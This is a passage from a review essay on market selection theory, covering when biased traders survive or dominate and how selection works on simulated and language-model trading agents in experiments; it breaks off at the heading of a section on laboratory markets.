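Market selection is just as slow to adapt, since wealth moves between traders the way a Bayesian's confidence moves between models. *Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors* (Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock, 2012) shows that when traders bet by the Kelly rule, the market price has low regret relative to the best trader. But if one trader always believes 75% and another always believes 25%, the price behaves like the Bayesian in the example. By day 600, the 25% trader has almost no money, and the price stays near 75% for most of the next 600 days even though the 25% trader is now right. If that trader's owner had closed its account, the price could not have recovered until someone else entered with a similar belief.

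Beygelzimer and colleagues also consider traders who bet partly on their own beliefs and partly follow the market. The price then settles on a frequency that gives more weight to recent outcomes, which should make the price respond faster to a change.

### Two remedies

Easley and colleagues propose two ways to make Bayesian learning less fragile. The first keeps the agent's confidence in unlikely models from falling almost to zero. After the update in round t, the agent adds 1/t² to its confidence in each model and rescales the total to one. The additions shrink fast enough to cause only a finite total loss, so if the chances never change, the agent's regret stays below a constant with high probability. In the rain example, the added confidence would let the agent recover in a few dozen days instead of about 600.

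If the true chances pass through n periods, the agent's regret relative to one that knows the periods in advance grows in proportion to n log T. Other no-regret algorithms also handle changes with logarithmic regret, but their regret grows even if nothing changes. Constant factors matter for survival, so a logarithmic bound doesn't guarantee that the agent will outlast a rival whose regret is also logarithmic. The remedy also requires every true model to be on the agent's list. An agent that considers only 50% and 70% would still settle on one of them, because the additions fade, whereas Massari's agent can keep mixing them indefinitely.

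The second remedy is for an agent whose list may omit the truth. The agent bets as a Bayesian but also calculates what a no-regret algorithm would have bet. If the Bayesian bets fall far enough behind, the agent switches permanently to the no-regret algorithm. The gap required for a switch grows a little faster than √t, so bad luck rarely causes one. If the truth is on the list, the probability of switching within T rounds is at most 1/T, and expected regret stays below a constant. If the truth isn't on the list, regret grows at most a little faster than √T.

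This limits the agent's losses per round but may do little to protect its wealth share. Suppose that the agent has three equally weighted models, the most accurate of which gives rain a 70% chance when the true chance is 60%, that every bet is at least 10% of wealth, and that trading lasts a million rounds. The paper's formula then triggers a switch only after about 890,000 rounds. By then, the agent's wealth relative to an accurate rival's has halved nearly 29,000 times. An owner could set a much lower threshold but would get more false alarms.

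### Which assumptions trading agents break

The survival theorem assumes that an agent's profits and losses determine how much it can bet next. Many software agents don't work this way. An agent may place orders of a fixed size, or its owner may withdraw every profit and cover every loss. Easley and colleagues note that in auctions and retail pricing, where payoffs often add up instead of compounding, a slow learner may earn money in every period and never face extinction. They expect something like the theorem to apply when past performance affects future budgets.

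The agents in the model also spend nothing. The result still holds if they all spend the same fraction of their wealth, but it can reverse if their owners withdraw different fractions, as in the earlier example of 5% and 2% withdrawals.

Price-taking is a poor assumption for agents that trade large amounts or rarely traded assets, and for reinforcement learners that discover that their orders move prices. Copies of one model that place the same orders can also move a price together, even if each account is small.

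Complete markets are rare too. A prediction-market agent may be able to bet on every outcome of a particular event, but a stock-trading agent can't bet separately on every possible future of a company. Easley and colleagues argue that the main force doesn't depend on the particular securities they model, only on agents repeatedly dividing their wealth among risky bets and reinvesting the proceeds. That is plausible for the wealth-ratio formula, but they prove their results only for complete markets.

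All the learners in the theorems also keep some money on every outcome, because an agent that bets everything on the wrong one is permanently ruined. Language-model agents may not follow this rule. In *Information Limits and Attractor Dynamics in Economies of Frontier LLM Agents*, Qian (2026) ran 40-round betting pools with agents based on Claude Opus 4.8. When three agents received signals of different quality, the one with the best signal ended with at least 99.9% of the wealth in all five runs, as the theory suggests. But two copies with identical information finished with unequal wealth in two of the four runs that Qian could score. They sometimes placed different all-in bets, and the copy that lost could not recover, so selection removed an agent that was as well informed as the survivor.

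It is also unclear whether language-model agents resemble either kind of learner. *Do LLM Agents Have Regret?* (Park, Liu and colleagues, 2024) found that the regret of the models it tested usually grew more slowly than the number of rounds, but that GPT-4's did not in some simple cases. Limited memory may be one obstacle. *Next-Token Prediction and Regret Minimization* (Mohri, Sanford and colleagues, 2026) proved that a model that predicts the next item in a sequence can be adjusted to have low regret if it can use the whole history, but that this is generally impossible if it can use only a fixed number of recent items. In the rain bet, a counting rule that remembered only the last 1,000 days would lose about 0.0005 a round forever, and would vanish in competition with a rule that kept a full count. A trading agent could avoid this by keeping a running total in its notes.

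Language models may also become worse at updating their beliefs during a long interaction. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu, 2026) used the internal activity of three open-weight models to estimate their beliefs about opponents in repeated games. Early updates were about as large as Bayes' rule requires, but later ones were too small and corresponded less closely to the evidence. Massari's theorem suggests that the smaller updates need not drive an agent out of the market, but the weaker correspondence looks more like the uneven updating that Easley and colleagues found harmful. The models had at most 70 billion parameters, and the problem may be smaller in stronger ones. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (Imran and colleagues, 2025) found that larger and more capable models update more consistently with Bayes' rule. More consistent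 updating would help a trading agent only if one of the hypotheses it considers about the market is true, or close enough to the truth for the agent to outlast its rivals.

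## Theory: how biased traders survive or come to dominate

The theorems that favour accurate traders assume that traders can bet on every outcome, that they choose their saving and investments according to standard preferences, and that at least one of them is right or can learn to be. When one of these assumptions fails, a biased trader can survive or even end up with almost all the wealth. In most known cases, the bias happens to make the trader's wealth grow, for example by leading the trader to take more risk or spend less.

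### Taking more risk

Accurate traders may not want the fastest possible growth, because it comes with more risk than they like. Suppose stocks return 4 percentage points a year more than a savings account on average, with a volatility (the standard deviation of the yearly return) of 20%. If a trader always keeps a fraction s of its wealth in stocks, the log of its wealth grows faster than the savings rate by

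s × 4% − ½ × s² × (20%)².

The first term is the reward for holding stocks. The second is the cost of volatility, which arises because recovering from a 20% loss takes a 25% gain.

In the standard model of investment, the fraction of wealth a trader puts in stocks is the expected premium divided by the product of risk aversion and variance. If the premium and variance are both 4%, an accurate trader with a risk aversion of 2 puts 4%/(2 × 4%), or half its wealth, in stocks and gains 1.5 points of growth a year. An optimist with the same risk aversion who thinks the premium is 8% puts everything in stocks and gains 2.0 points. This is the fastest growth any fraction can give, and a Kelly bettor with correct beliefs would invest the same way. An optimist who thought the premium was 12% would borrow to hold 150% of its wealth in stocks and would gain 1.5 points, the same as the accurate trader.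 Optimists who expected an even higher premium would grow more slowly than the accurate trader.

With a growth advantage of half a percentage point a year, the optimist takes about 140 years to double its wealth relative to the accurate trader's, and has only about a 61% chance of being ahead after 30 years.

Overconfidence can have the same effect as optimism. A trader who knows the premium but thinks volatility is about 14% also puts everything in stocks. In *The Survival of Noise Traders in Financial Markets*, De Long, Shleifer and colleagues (1991) studied traders who underestimate variance but don't affect prices. They found that these traders can earn higher expected returns than rational investors with similar risk aversion, and that their chance of eventually holding a large share of all wealth can be close to one.

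An earlier model, in *Noise Trader Risk in Financial Markets* (De Long, Shleifer and colleagues, 1990), lets mistaken traders move prices. These "noise traders" treat mistaken beliefs or irrelevant signals as information. In the model, two assets pay the same fixed dividend. Traders can always exchange the first for its face value. The second is in fixed supply, so its price depends on what the next buyers will pay, and some of those buyers are noise traders whose optimism varies at random. Each trader buys when young and has to sell when old. An accurate trader may therefore know that the second asset is cheap and still lose money on it, because the noise traders may be even more pessimistic when the accurate trader has to sell. This risk keeps accurate traders from betting heavily, so the asset can stay cheap, and whoever holds more of it earns more. If the noise traders are optimistic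 on average, they hold more of it and are rewarded for bearing a risk that they create.

Their average return, minus that of the accurate traders, is

m − (1 + r)²(m² + v)/(2γnv),

where m is their average optimism, v is the variance of their opinions, n is their share of the population, r is the dividend and γ measures risk aversion. The first m is the gain from holding more of the risky asset. The m² is the higher price that their own optimism makes them pay, and the v next to it is the cost of bad timing, since they buy most when other noise traders are buying too. The denominator reflects the reluctance of accurate traders to bet against them. Pessimists always earn less than accurate traders, and so do extreme optimists. Rearranging the formula shows that moderate optimism pays only if γn√v is greater than (1 + r)², so it doesn't pay if noise traders are few or their opinions barely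 change.

Higher average returns don't guarantee survival. De Long and colleagues point out that a few noise traders might become very rich while nearly all the others end up poor. They could not find a tractable way to follow wealth over time in this model, so they instead studied imitation, with new investors copying whichever strategy had recently earned more. Noise traders then die out if their share of investors starts below a certain threshold and take over if it starts above it. If the dividend is also risky and imitation is slow, their expected long-run share stays above zero, because when they are rare they hardly move the price against themselves but still earn the reward for holding more of the risky asset. But if new investors also consider the risk behind each strategy's returns, the influence of noise traders shrinks over time.

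### How spending cancels the advantage

In the theorems of Sandroni and of Blume and Easley, traders also choose how much to spend based on what they expect to earn. In the stock example, the accurate trader expects 2 points a year from its half share in stocks and subtracts 1 for risk, so it considers the investment as good as a certain gain of 1 point. The optimist expects 8 points and subtracts 4 for risk, which leaves the equivalent of a certain gain of 4. With standard preferences and a risk aversion of 2, a trader spends an extra half-point of its wealth a year for each extra point of equivalent certain gain. The optimist therefore spends 1.5 points a year more than the accurate trader. Its investments grow only 0.5 points faster, so it falls behind by 1 point a year. This equals the relative entropy of its beliefs, 2 points a year, divided by its risk aversion.

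Market prices also put the optimist at a disadvantage. The example holds the premium at 4%, but if accurate traders own almost all the wealth, they also have to own almost all the stocks, and with a risk aversion of 2 they will do that only if the premium is 8%. An optimist who expects twice that premium borrows to hold stocks worth twice its wealth. Its investments grow 2 points a year faster than the accurate trader's, but it spends 6 points more, so it now falls behind by 4 points a year.

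This reply depends on traders' spending. *The Price Impact and Survival of Irrational Traders* (Kogan, Ross and colleagues, 2006) models traders who consume nothing until a distant final date. A moderately optimistic trader then outlasts an accurate one if their risk aversion, γ, is above 1. The optimist can overestimate annual dividend growth by up to 2(γ − 1) times the variance. At a risk aversion of 2 and a volatility of 20%, this limit is 8 percentage points. An optimist within the limit ends up with almost all the wealth, while a more extreme optimist or any pessimist ends up with almost none. At a risk aversion of 1 the limit is zero, because the accurate trader already invests in the way that maximizes the growth of their wealth.

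The reply can also fail for traders who are wrong about volatility. Suppose a trader thinks volatility is about 16% when it is 20%. It puts 75% of its wealth in stocks, which adds 0.375 percentage points a year to its growth compared with the accurate trader. It also spends 0.25 points more, which leaves it 0.125 points ahead. This fits the 1991 result, in which noise traders come to dominate even though they consume more. The trader's error affects only how much stock it holds and how much it spends, because it can choose only between stocks and savings. If it could also trade options, whose value depends on how much prices move, it would bet on calm markets and lose money to traders who knew better.

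The market selection hypothesis holds if either the economy's resources or relative risk aversion is bounded. In later work, Kogan, Ross and colleagues found that it can't be extended much beyond these cases. Without either bound, a trader's attitude to risk may change so much as the economy grows that the change outweighs the errors in its forecasts.

### Missing markets

Blume and Easley showed that their theorem fails in incomplete markets, where survival can depend on traders' preferences as well as their beliefs. A trader with wrong beliefs may outlast an accurate one by saving much more.

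Suppose two agents each earn $100 this year. Next year, each has a 90% chance of earning $100 again and a 10% chance of earning $50. One agent knows this, while the other puts the chance of a bad year at 30%. Both have logarithmic utility and care equally about the two years, and their only option is to save at no interest. The accurate agent saves about $4 and the pessimist about $11.

If there were a market in insurance against the bad year, the pessimist's error would cost it money. At 20 cents for each dollar of cover, the accurate agent would willingly sell to the pessimist, which would lose an average of 10 cents per dollar of cover. Without that market, the pessimist's error only makes it save more.

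*Wealth Dynamics in a Bond Economy with Heterogeneous Beliefs* (Cogley, Sargent and Tsyrennikov, 2013) models an economy in which one type of agent knows how incomes behave and the other is still learning by Bayes' rule. In the model, the learner loses wealth to the informed agent when markets are complete, but gains wealth from the informed agent when some securities are missing.

Missing markets protect a biased agent only if it would have lost money in them. If the pessimist could buy insurance but not save, its error would cost it as much as before and bring no benefit. Agents that live off their investments also lose much of the protection if they have logarithmic utility, because they then spend the same fraction of their wealth whatever they expect to earn.

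### Recursive utility

Standard models use one number to describe both a trader's risk aversion and its elasticity of intertemporal substitution (IES), which measures how readily it postpones spending when returns improve. In these models, the IES always equals one divided by risk aversion, so a trader with a risk aversion of 2 has an IES of 0.5. Recursive utility lets the two vary separately. It is called recursive because a trader's satisfaction today depends on what it spends today and on the satisfaction it expects tomorrow, which depends in turn on the day after.

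The IES determines whether optimism leads to more saving or less. In the stock example, the optimist values its investments at 3 points a year more than the accurate trader values its own. Its extra saving is (IES − 1) times those 3 points. The table varies only the IES, holding prices and risk aversion at their starting values.

| IES | Extra growth of investments | Extra saving | Optimist's gain on the accurate trader |
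|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 points a year | −1.5 | −1.0 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 2.0 |

Borovička (2020), in *Survival and Long-Run Dynamics with Heterogeneous Beliefs under Recursive Preferences*, showed that when the two traders also determine prices, one with wrong beliefs can coexist indefinitely with a more accurate one, or drive it out, for a wide range of plausible preferences. As one trader gets richer, prices come to reflect its beliefs, and the poorer trader thinks those prices are badly wrong. The poorer trader therefore expects high returns from betting against them. If its IES is above 1, it also saves more, which Borovička calls "outsaving" its extinction. This mechanism helps whichever trader is poorer, so both can survive.

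QuantEcon's *Survival and Long-Run Dynamics under Recursive Preferences*, an online lecture on this work, calculates the outcomes for an economy whose growth has a volatility of 2%. One trader knows the average growth rate, the other overestimates it by half a percentage point, and both have an IES of about 1.5. If their risk aversion is between 0.39 and 1.47, the accurate trader takes over. Between 1.47 and about 10.7, both survive. Above 10.7, the optimist takes over. High risk aversion keeps both traders' bets small but raises the premium on risky assets, and the optimist holds more of those. Below 0.39, either trader can take over, because traders with such low risk aversion make riskier bets after losing money, so early bad luck tends to lead to more losses.

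Coexistence is possible only if risk aversion is greater than 1/IES, while chance can determine the winner only if risk aversion is less than 1/IES. Under standard preferences, the two are equal and the more accurate trader always wins. Pessimists can also survive under recursive utility, but for a much narrower range of preferences.

The traders in this model never revise their beliefs, and a biased trader that learned would lose its mistaken reason to save. The biased trader stays rich by giving up spending it would have preferred if it had known the truth, so its survival doesn't mean it is doing well by its own standards. But the market doesn't correct this, and Borovička found that even a trader with arbitrarily large errors can coexist with an accurate one. *Wealth Dynamics and Asset Prices with Recursive Preferences and Heterogeneous Beliefs* (Rieger, 2018) combines recursive utility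 with limits on borrowing, and in its numerical simulations traders with mistaken expectations also survived.

### Influence without wealth

In the betting market, an agent with 1% of the wealth has 1% of the influence on prices, so a biased agent that loses nearly all its wealth has almost no effect on prices. Kogan and colleagues showed that in some other markets, such an agent can still affect prices substantially.

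The paper starts with a one-period example. A stock pays a dividend between 0 and 1, and very low dividends are unlikely. If everyone has logarithmic utility and correct beliefs, the stock's price is half that of a safe bond that pays 1. A noise trader then enters and buys nearly all of the economy's output in the worst cases, plus a small fixed amount in all others. If the worst cases are dividends below 0.001, which have a one-in-a-million chance, these purchases take only about 0.3% of all wealth, but they cut the stock's price to about a quarter of the bond's.

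This happens because the noise trader takes 99.9% of the output in the worst cases, leaving everyone else 0.1%. A trader with logarithmic utility who has a thousandth as much to consume will pay a thousand times as much for a little more, so the others put a very high value on any asset that pays out in those cases. The bond pays out then and the stock pays almost nothing, so the bond becomes much more valuable relative to the stock. The effect would be weaker if traders had some other income in a disaster.

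The same thing can happen gradually in a market where traders hold only stocks and bonds. Kogan and colleagues simulated a pessimist who underestimates dividend growth by 4.5 percentage points a year in a 400-year economy. By year 150, the accurate trader almost certainly owns nearly everything. But over a wide range of outcomes, the stock's expected reward per unit of risk is still about three times what it would have been without the pessimist. This happens because the pessimist holds less stock than the accurate trader for a long time, without needing to borrow or make extreme bets, and so would be relatively rich after a disaster.

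The long horizon matters here because the stock pays only at the end, so its price today depends on what might happen over centuries. A nearly bankrupt pessimist has much less influence on the price of an asset that pays out tomorrow. In later work, Kogan and colleagues attribute traders' influence on prices to how much their shares of consumption fluctuate, rather than how large those shares are.

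### When every trader is wrong

In the basic betting market, the least wrong agent ends up with almost all the money, even if no agent is right. If the chance of rain is 60% and the only two agents believe it is 50% and 70%, the 50% agent wins and the price settles at 50%. Had the two stayed equally rich, the price would have been the correct 60%.

Two agents that believe an event has a 50% and a 70% chance, when the true chance is 60%, can both stay in the market if they partly trust the price. Suppose each agent bets according to the average of its own belief and the market price. When the 50% agent owns almost everything, the price is about 50%, so the 70% agent bets 60% and its wealth share grows. When the 70% agent owns almost everything, the price is about 70%, so the 50% agent bets 60% and its share grows, which means neither can drive out the other. The price keeps moving between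 50% and 70%. Its log score is on average about 0.007 a round worse than that of the true probability, roughly a third of the gap for the better agent's own belief. The more weight the agents put on the price, the closer it stays to 60%.

Bottazzi and colleagues explain this by showing that when traders shade their bets towards the price, their shares of wealth change in the same way as an under-reacting learner's confidence in each of its models. Massari studied a learner of this kind. Bottazzi and colleagues prove that, in the long run, such a learner is at least as accurate as its best model and may be more accurate. The price in such a market can therefore end up more accurate than any of the beliefs behind it, even though the surviving traders all have wrong beliefs.

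This advantage depends on how the models are wrong. Suppose rain has an 80% chance after a rainy day and a 20% chance after a dry one, but every agent considers only two models, a constant 30% chance and a constant 70% chance. An agent that averages the two models forecasts 50% every day and loses 0.193 a round. Another agent starts each day with equal confidence in both models and updates only on the previous day's weather. It forecasts 58% after rain and 42% after a dry day, and loses only about 0.109 a round. Bottazzi and colleagues found that only rules that copy the most successful competitors reliably survive in every such case, and these rules require information about everyone in the market.

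Who survives may also depend on the mix of biases. In Muraviev's model, where investors interpret a public signal about growth, the most accurate investor outlasts the others if all are overconfident about the signal or all are underconfident. When some are overconfident and others underconfident, the result is harder to predict. An investor who gets the signal's direction wrong can sometimes outlast one who gets it right but trusts the signal far too much.

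### Newcomers and self-fulfilling beliefs

In all these models, the same traders stay forever and their beliefs don't affect the true probabilities. *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies, Quasi-Non-Ergodicity & Wealth Inequality* (Bouchaud and Farmer, 2020) drops both assumptions. Agents in its model bet on a public signal, such as whether a newspaper article is optimistic, and the true chance of an optimistic article equals the average belief of all living agents. If the agents live forever and learn from all past signals, they soon agree. In simulations with half a million agents, nearly all disagreement disappeared within 75 rounds, although the agents settled on a different probability in each run.

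If newcomers with random opinions and no memory of earlier signals occasionally replace the old agents, disagreement never ends. The price also fails to reveal the true chance, because the true chance is the simple average of the agents' beliefs, while the price weights each belief by the agent's wealth. Suppose nine agents believe 50%, and a tenth, who owns half of all the wealth, believes 90%. The true chance is 54%, but the price is 70%. The market in this model doesn't favour accurate beliefs. Bold bets make a few lucky agents very rich, and their opinions then dominate the price.

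### What these conditions mean for AI agents

An AI agent's owner can partly choose its attitude to risk. In the stock example, the owner of the accurate agent could lower its risk aversion from 2 to 1. The agent would then put everything in stocks and match the optimist's growth without sharing its mistake. Optimism helps only because the accurate agent is more cautious than is best for growth, and owners may have good reasons to want that caution.

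Limits on leverage can help the most overconfident agents. An agent that thinks the premium is 20% would borrow to hold two and a half times its wealth in stocks, and would fall behind the savings account by 2.5 points a year. If its owner forbids borrowing, it puts everything in stocks and beats the savings account by 2.0 points a year, more than the accurate agent does. This safety rule would prevent the losses from its overconfidence, and its owner could not detect the error from its results. Restricting an agent to a few simple assets can have a similar effect, as it did for the trader who was wrong about volatility.

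The owner also sets the spending rule. If the owner withdraws a fixed percentage each year, the optimist keeps its half-point advantage over the accurate agent. An owner who withdraws more when the agent forecasts high profits behaves like a trader with a low IES and drains the optimist's account. If owners instead add money in response to such forecasts, as a trader with a high IES would, agents that exaggerate their prospects would grow fastest, even if their trades were no better than anyone else's.

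Many agents may also run on the same model and share its errors. Suppose the true chance of rain is 60%, but agents that all put it at 70% own 99% of the wealth. Trading moves no money among them, so only an outsider can correct the price. An accurate outsider that starts with the other 1% would typically need about 200 rounds to own half the wealth. If the outsider instead ran on a different model and put the chance at 50%, it would need about 1,900 rounds, and the price would eventually settle near 50%, about as far from the true chance as it started.

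## Experiments and simulations in which losing traders are removed

In theory, biased traders can survive if their bias leads them to reinvest more of their wealth than accurate traders do. Kendall and Oprea (2018), in *Are biased beliefs fit to survive?*, tested whether people behave this way. Their subjects divided wealth between consumption and two securities whose values depended on the Monty Hall problem. In the usual version, a prize is behind one of three doors. You pick a door, and a host who knows where the prize is opens another door with nothing behind it. Most people think the two remaining doors are equally likely to hide the prize, but the one you didn't pick has a two-thirds chance.

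In the main treatment, most subjects formed severely biased beliefs and consumed too much. The minority with unbiased beliefs consumed close to the optimal amount. In the betting market, a trader who splits its money evenly between two outcomes when one has a two-thirds chance falls behind an accurate trader by about 0.057 in log wealth each round. If the accurate trader consumed 10% of its wealth each round, the biased one would have to consume less than 5% to keep up. The biased subjects consumed too much, so both their bets and their spending would make them fall behind.

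Kendall and Oprea take this as strong support for the market selection hypothesis, and it addresses the worry about over-investment for people facing this kind of puzzle. But the link between bias and spending may not hold for AI agents. People who misjudge probabilities may also plan their spending badly, whereas an AI agent's owner usually decides how much to withdraw.

### Selection by wealth and selection by utility

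LeBaron (2010), in *Wealth Dynamics and a Bias Toward Momentum Trading*, simulated 143 forecasting rules that invested in a stock and a safe asset for 500 years. The stock's expected return drifted slowly up and down, and traders could only estimate it from past returns. Each week, every rule updated its forecast:

new forecast = µ + m × (old forecast − µ) + g × (latest return − old forecast).

Here µ is the long-run average return, m is the rule's memory, and g is its gain, meaning how strongly it reacts to the latest surprise. The rule forecast best with m = 0.95 and g = 0.0164. The best gain is small because a single week's return is mostly noise.

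Wealth concentrated on the best rule when all the traders had logarithmic utility, but when LeBaron raised their risk aversion to 3, it concentrated on rules with a memory of about 1.00 and a gain of about 0.06. These rules put too much weight on recent returns, as momentum traders do. Wealth began to shift towards them within five simulated years, and the shift was large after 20.

Rearranging the formula suggests why this bias helps. Under both the best rule and the winning rule, the gap between the forecast and the average shrinks by 6% to 7% a week, but the winning rule adds 3.7 times as much of each new return. Its forecasts are therefore nearly right, except that they swing almost four times as far from the average. A trader with a risk aversion of 3 reacts to a forecast only a third as strongly as a log-optimal trader, so the exaggerated swings roughly offset the trader's caution.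 Optimism helped cautious stock investors in the same way.

The winning traders are worse off by their own standards. LeBaron calculated the certain return that a trader with a risk aversion of 3 would accept in place of each rule's risky returns. It was 5.25% a year for the best forecasts but only 2.91% for the rule that gathered the most wealth. Selection by utility would favour the best forecasts, but someone would have to compare strategies, allow for their risk and switch, whereas selection by wealth happens through compounding alone. LeBaron concludes that any movement towards the best forecasts would have to come from traders who actively switch, and that compounding slowly works against it. An owner of several AI agents who always keeps the one with the largest balance would be selecting by wealth.

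### Dependence on the mix of strategies

LeBaron's traders don't affect prices, so a rule earns the same return however many others use it. In the betting market, prices cancel out of the ratio of two agents' wealth because neither agent's bets depend on prices. Most real strategies respond to prices, so their profits depend on who else is trading.

*How Market Ecology Explains Market Malfunction* (Scholl, Calinescu and Farmer, 2020) models a stock market with three strategies. Value investors buy when the price is below their estimate of what future dividends are worth. Trend followers buy after the price has risen. Noise traders use the value investors' estimate multiplied by a random error with a half-life of about six years. Broadly, each strategy did best when it held little of the wealth. Value investors also earned much more when noise traders were richer.

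All three strategies earned the same average return, about 2.05% a year, when noise traders held 42% of the wealth. Noise traders also had the steadiest returns then, with a volatility of 4.1% compared with 6.8% for value investors, so an owner who allowed for risk would have preferred them. These noise traders have some idea of the stock's value, but they make large and lasting errors, and selection doesn't remove them.

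The market also approached this balance very slowly. After 200 simulated years, wealth shares were often more than 20% away from it. Scholl and colleagues varied how strongly capital followed returns, from a tenth of simple reinvestment to three times as much, and this barely changed the speed. Luck was the main obstacle. They estimate the number of years needed to confirm that one strategy is better than another as

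(s/difference in Sharpe ratios)²,

where s is the required number of standard deviations and the Sharpe ratio is a strategy's average annual return divided by its volatility. Confirming at two standard deviations that a strategy with a ratio of 0.6 beats an index fund with a ratio of 0.5 takes about 400 years. With two years of results, an owner could confirm only a difference of about 1.4, nearly three times the index fund's entire ratio.

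*FinEvo* (Zou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) simulated 20 types of trader on one exchange. Some followed fixed rules, some used deep-learning forecasts or reinforcement learning, and some were language-model agents based on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. Three processes changed each type's share of the population. Selection favoured types with above-average estimated value, innovation pulled the shares towards a random mix, and random shocks disturbed them.

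Which types spread depended heavily on conditions. Language-model traders came to dominate after a burst of bad news, but after good news the leading strategy lost ground and several types shared the market. In a simulation of 7 July 2025 using real news, two deep-learning forecasters, Informer and TimeMixer, prevailed, while most other types lost money. FinCon, a language-model trader that did well after bad news, lost 69%. Over longer periods, language-model traders ranked consistently high in both rising and falling markets. The largest type averaged 45% of the population in rising markets but only 24% in falling ones.

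Zou and colleagues argue that a strategy's success depends on its competitors, but their main experiments vary the news, the market phase and the strength of each process while keeping the same traders, so they don't isolate the effect of any particular rival. Each type's share also follows a noisy estimate of its long-run value instead of account balances, so a type can spread without its traders getting richer. The profits are also unlike those in real markets, with TimeMixer gaining about 670% in a single day.

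Newcomers had a clearer effect. The largest type averaged 34% of the population in the full model, 53% without innovation, and 7% without selection.

### Who has to leave

*Selection mechanisms affect volatility in evolving markets* (Dewhurst, Arnold and Van Oort, 2019) compared rules for removing traders from simulated markets of 100 traders who placed random orders. Each trader had fixed settings, including how far its orders could stray from the current price. About once a simulated day, the program removed some traders and added new ones, whose settings it usually drew from those of the survivors. One rule removed the 10% of traders with the lowest profits. Another picked ten traders at random and kept each with a probability equal to its share of the group's profits.

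Those shares add up to one, so if all ten made a profit, only one of them stayed on average. Both rules therefore removed about the same number of traders, but the profit-share rule removed good traders almost as often as bad ones. A trader that earned twice as much as each of the other nine would still leave 82% of the time. Average profits were about ten times as high under the bottom-tenth rule as under a mixture of the two, and they were lowest under the profit-share rule alone. Traders' orders also moved closer to the current price over time under the bottom-tenth rule, but not under the profit-share rule alone. When the removal rule included profit shares, market volatility depended much more closely on the traders' own settings.

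Dewhurst and colleagues liken the first rule to investors who avoid the worst performers and the second to investors who chase the highest profits. Their simulations can't establish which kind of investor the owners of real trading agents resemble.

Keeping only the best performers can also reduce the variety of strategies. Chen (2026), in *Decomposing Financial Market Dynamics via Mechanism Analysis in an Evolutionary Multi-Agent Simulation*, bred successive generations of 120 simulated, biased traders. Breeding from the top fifth left one kind of strategy dominant, while breeding from the best trader in each niche preserved several. Even with selection, stronger biases raised an index of borrowing, herding and failures by 10 to 14 points out of 100, most clearly in a rising market with heavy borrowing.

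Some removal rules also bring in new money. *Be Water* (Chen, 2026) simulated 10,000 rule-based traders on five years of past prices. When a trader's wealth fell 40% below its peak, the program replaced it with a new trader holding $10,000. Half of the new traders copied a top performer. Trend followers came to dominate, and total wealth grew from $100 million to over $110 million. But a trader that had never made a profit had at most $6,000 left when it was replaced, so each such replacement added at least $4,000. Just 2,500 of these would add at least $10 million, and the simulation had tens of thousands of replacements in all. The growth may therefore have come more from what Friedman called resources from outside than from good trading. The simulation also had no trading costs, and the traders couldn't affect prices.

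### What the survivors are good at

Selection makes agents accurate only if errors cost them money. In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) gave populations of 20 agents an arithmetic problem with five-digit numbers in each of 25 rounds. All the agents ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in their instructions. Each started with 1,000 units of currency and received 100 for any answer. When an agent went bankrupt, a new one replaced it, using a rewritten version of the instructions from one of the five most profitable survivors.

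In one version, a wrong answer cost 500 units, so an agent had to be right 80% of the time to break even. Average accuracy rose from 37% to 94%. In the other, errors cost nothing, but each token of output (a word or part of a word) cost one unit. At first, the average agent used about 310 tokens, enough to bankrupt it in the fifth round. Accuracy fell to 10% as instructions such as "Silence is mandatory" spread and stopped agents from working through the problem. Nobody told the agents the rules or how they were doing, so they were not gaming the rules.

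Pilgrim and colleagues also removed agents at random, and accuracy rose to 67%. This rise was not statistically significant over ten runs, but it suggests that rewriting alone may favour careful instructions. Selection may explain only part of the rise to 94%. The fall to 10% is stronger evidence of selection's effect, because it went against this tendency. However, the agents never traded with one another, so an accurate agent could not profit from a rival's mistakes.

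In *Economy of Minds* (Qi, Su and colleagues, 2026), agents bid for the right to take the next step in a task, and the winner pays its bid to the agent that took the previous step. An agent that bids more than its steps earn will eventually go bankrupt, so the market penalises overconfidence. But every agent also pays rent, and one that is always outbid earns nothing. An overconfident agent could therefore bankrupt a better one before going bankrupt itself.

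On maths problems, a population of agents based on a small Llama model, with short output limits, improved from 16% accuracy to 44% on average and 57% in the best run. A single unrestricted agent scored 52%. On financial questions, the full system averaged 52.5%. It averaged 48% without auctions and 26% without the process that replaces bankrupt agents with corrected or varied versions. Replacing bankrupt agents this way therefore seems to have mattered more than the auctions.

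People can also survive without being good at prediction. In *Selection Pressure in Repeated Contests* (Duffy, Holdahl and colleagues, 2026), 336 people competed in groups of four for shares of a prize worth 100. Each person had a budget of 100, received a share of the prize proportional to how much they invested, and kept whatever they didn't invest. At random intervals, a newcomer replaced whoever had earned least in the latest round or, in the control groups, someone chosen at random.

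If every player invests 18.75, the profit-maximising amount, each earns 106.25. If one player invests 25 instead, that player's earnings fall to about 105.8, but the others' fall further, to about 104.3, so the player gives up some profit to become safer. A player who invests 25 never earns less than the average of the other players, whatever they do, and so doesn't need to predict their behaviour.

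After the first three replacements, players facing removal invested 25.0 on average, compared with 27.7 in the control groups. Over the whole experiment, they also earned more per round, 99.9 compared with 96.6, so selection reduced wasteful competition. The people who survived at least two removals had started with investments closer to 25 than those who left sooner, but they had not been better at predicting their rivals' investments at the start. The two groups' average errors were 10.4 and 11.2, and the difference was not statistically significant.

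High earnings may not identify the traders who make prices accurate either. *The Effect of Financial Selection in Experimental Asset Markets* (Gladyrev, Powell and Shestakova, 2014) reports seven sessions in which six people traded an asset with known average dividends in three successive markets. The six were then split into the two highest earners, the two in the middle and the two lowest, and each pair joined four novices in a new market. Prices strayed furthest from the asset's value in the markets with the lowest earners, but they were no more accurate with the highest earners than with the middle pair. Across all the groups, pricing errors were larger when the experienced traders had unusually high or low earnings, apparently because those traders had come from markets with larger bubbles. Seven sessions are too few to settle the question, but the results don't suggest that keeping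 only the highest earners would have made prices more accurate.

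## Laboratory markets with language-model traders

Market selection can act on language-model traders only if they differ in their biases and the more biased ones lose money to the others. Laboratory markets are a good place to check this because the researcher knows what the asset is worth.

### The standard experiment

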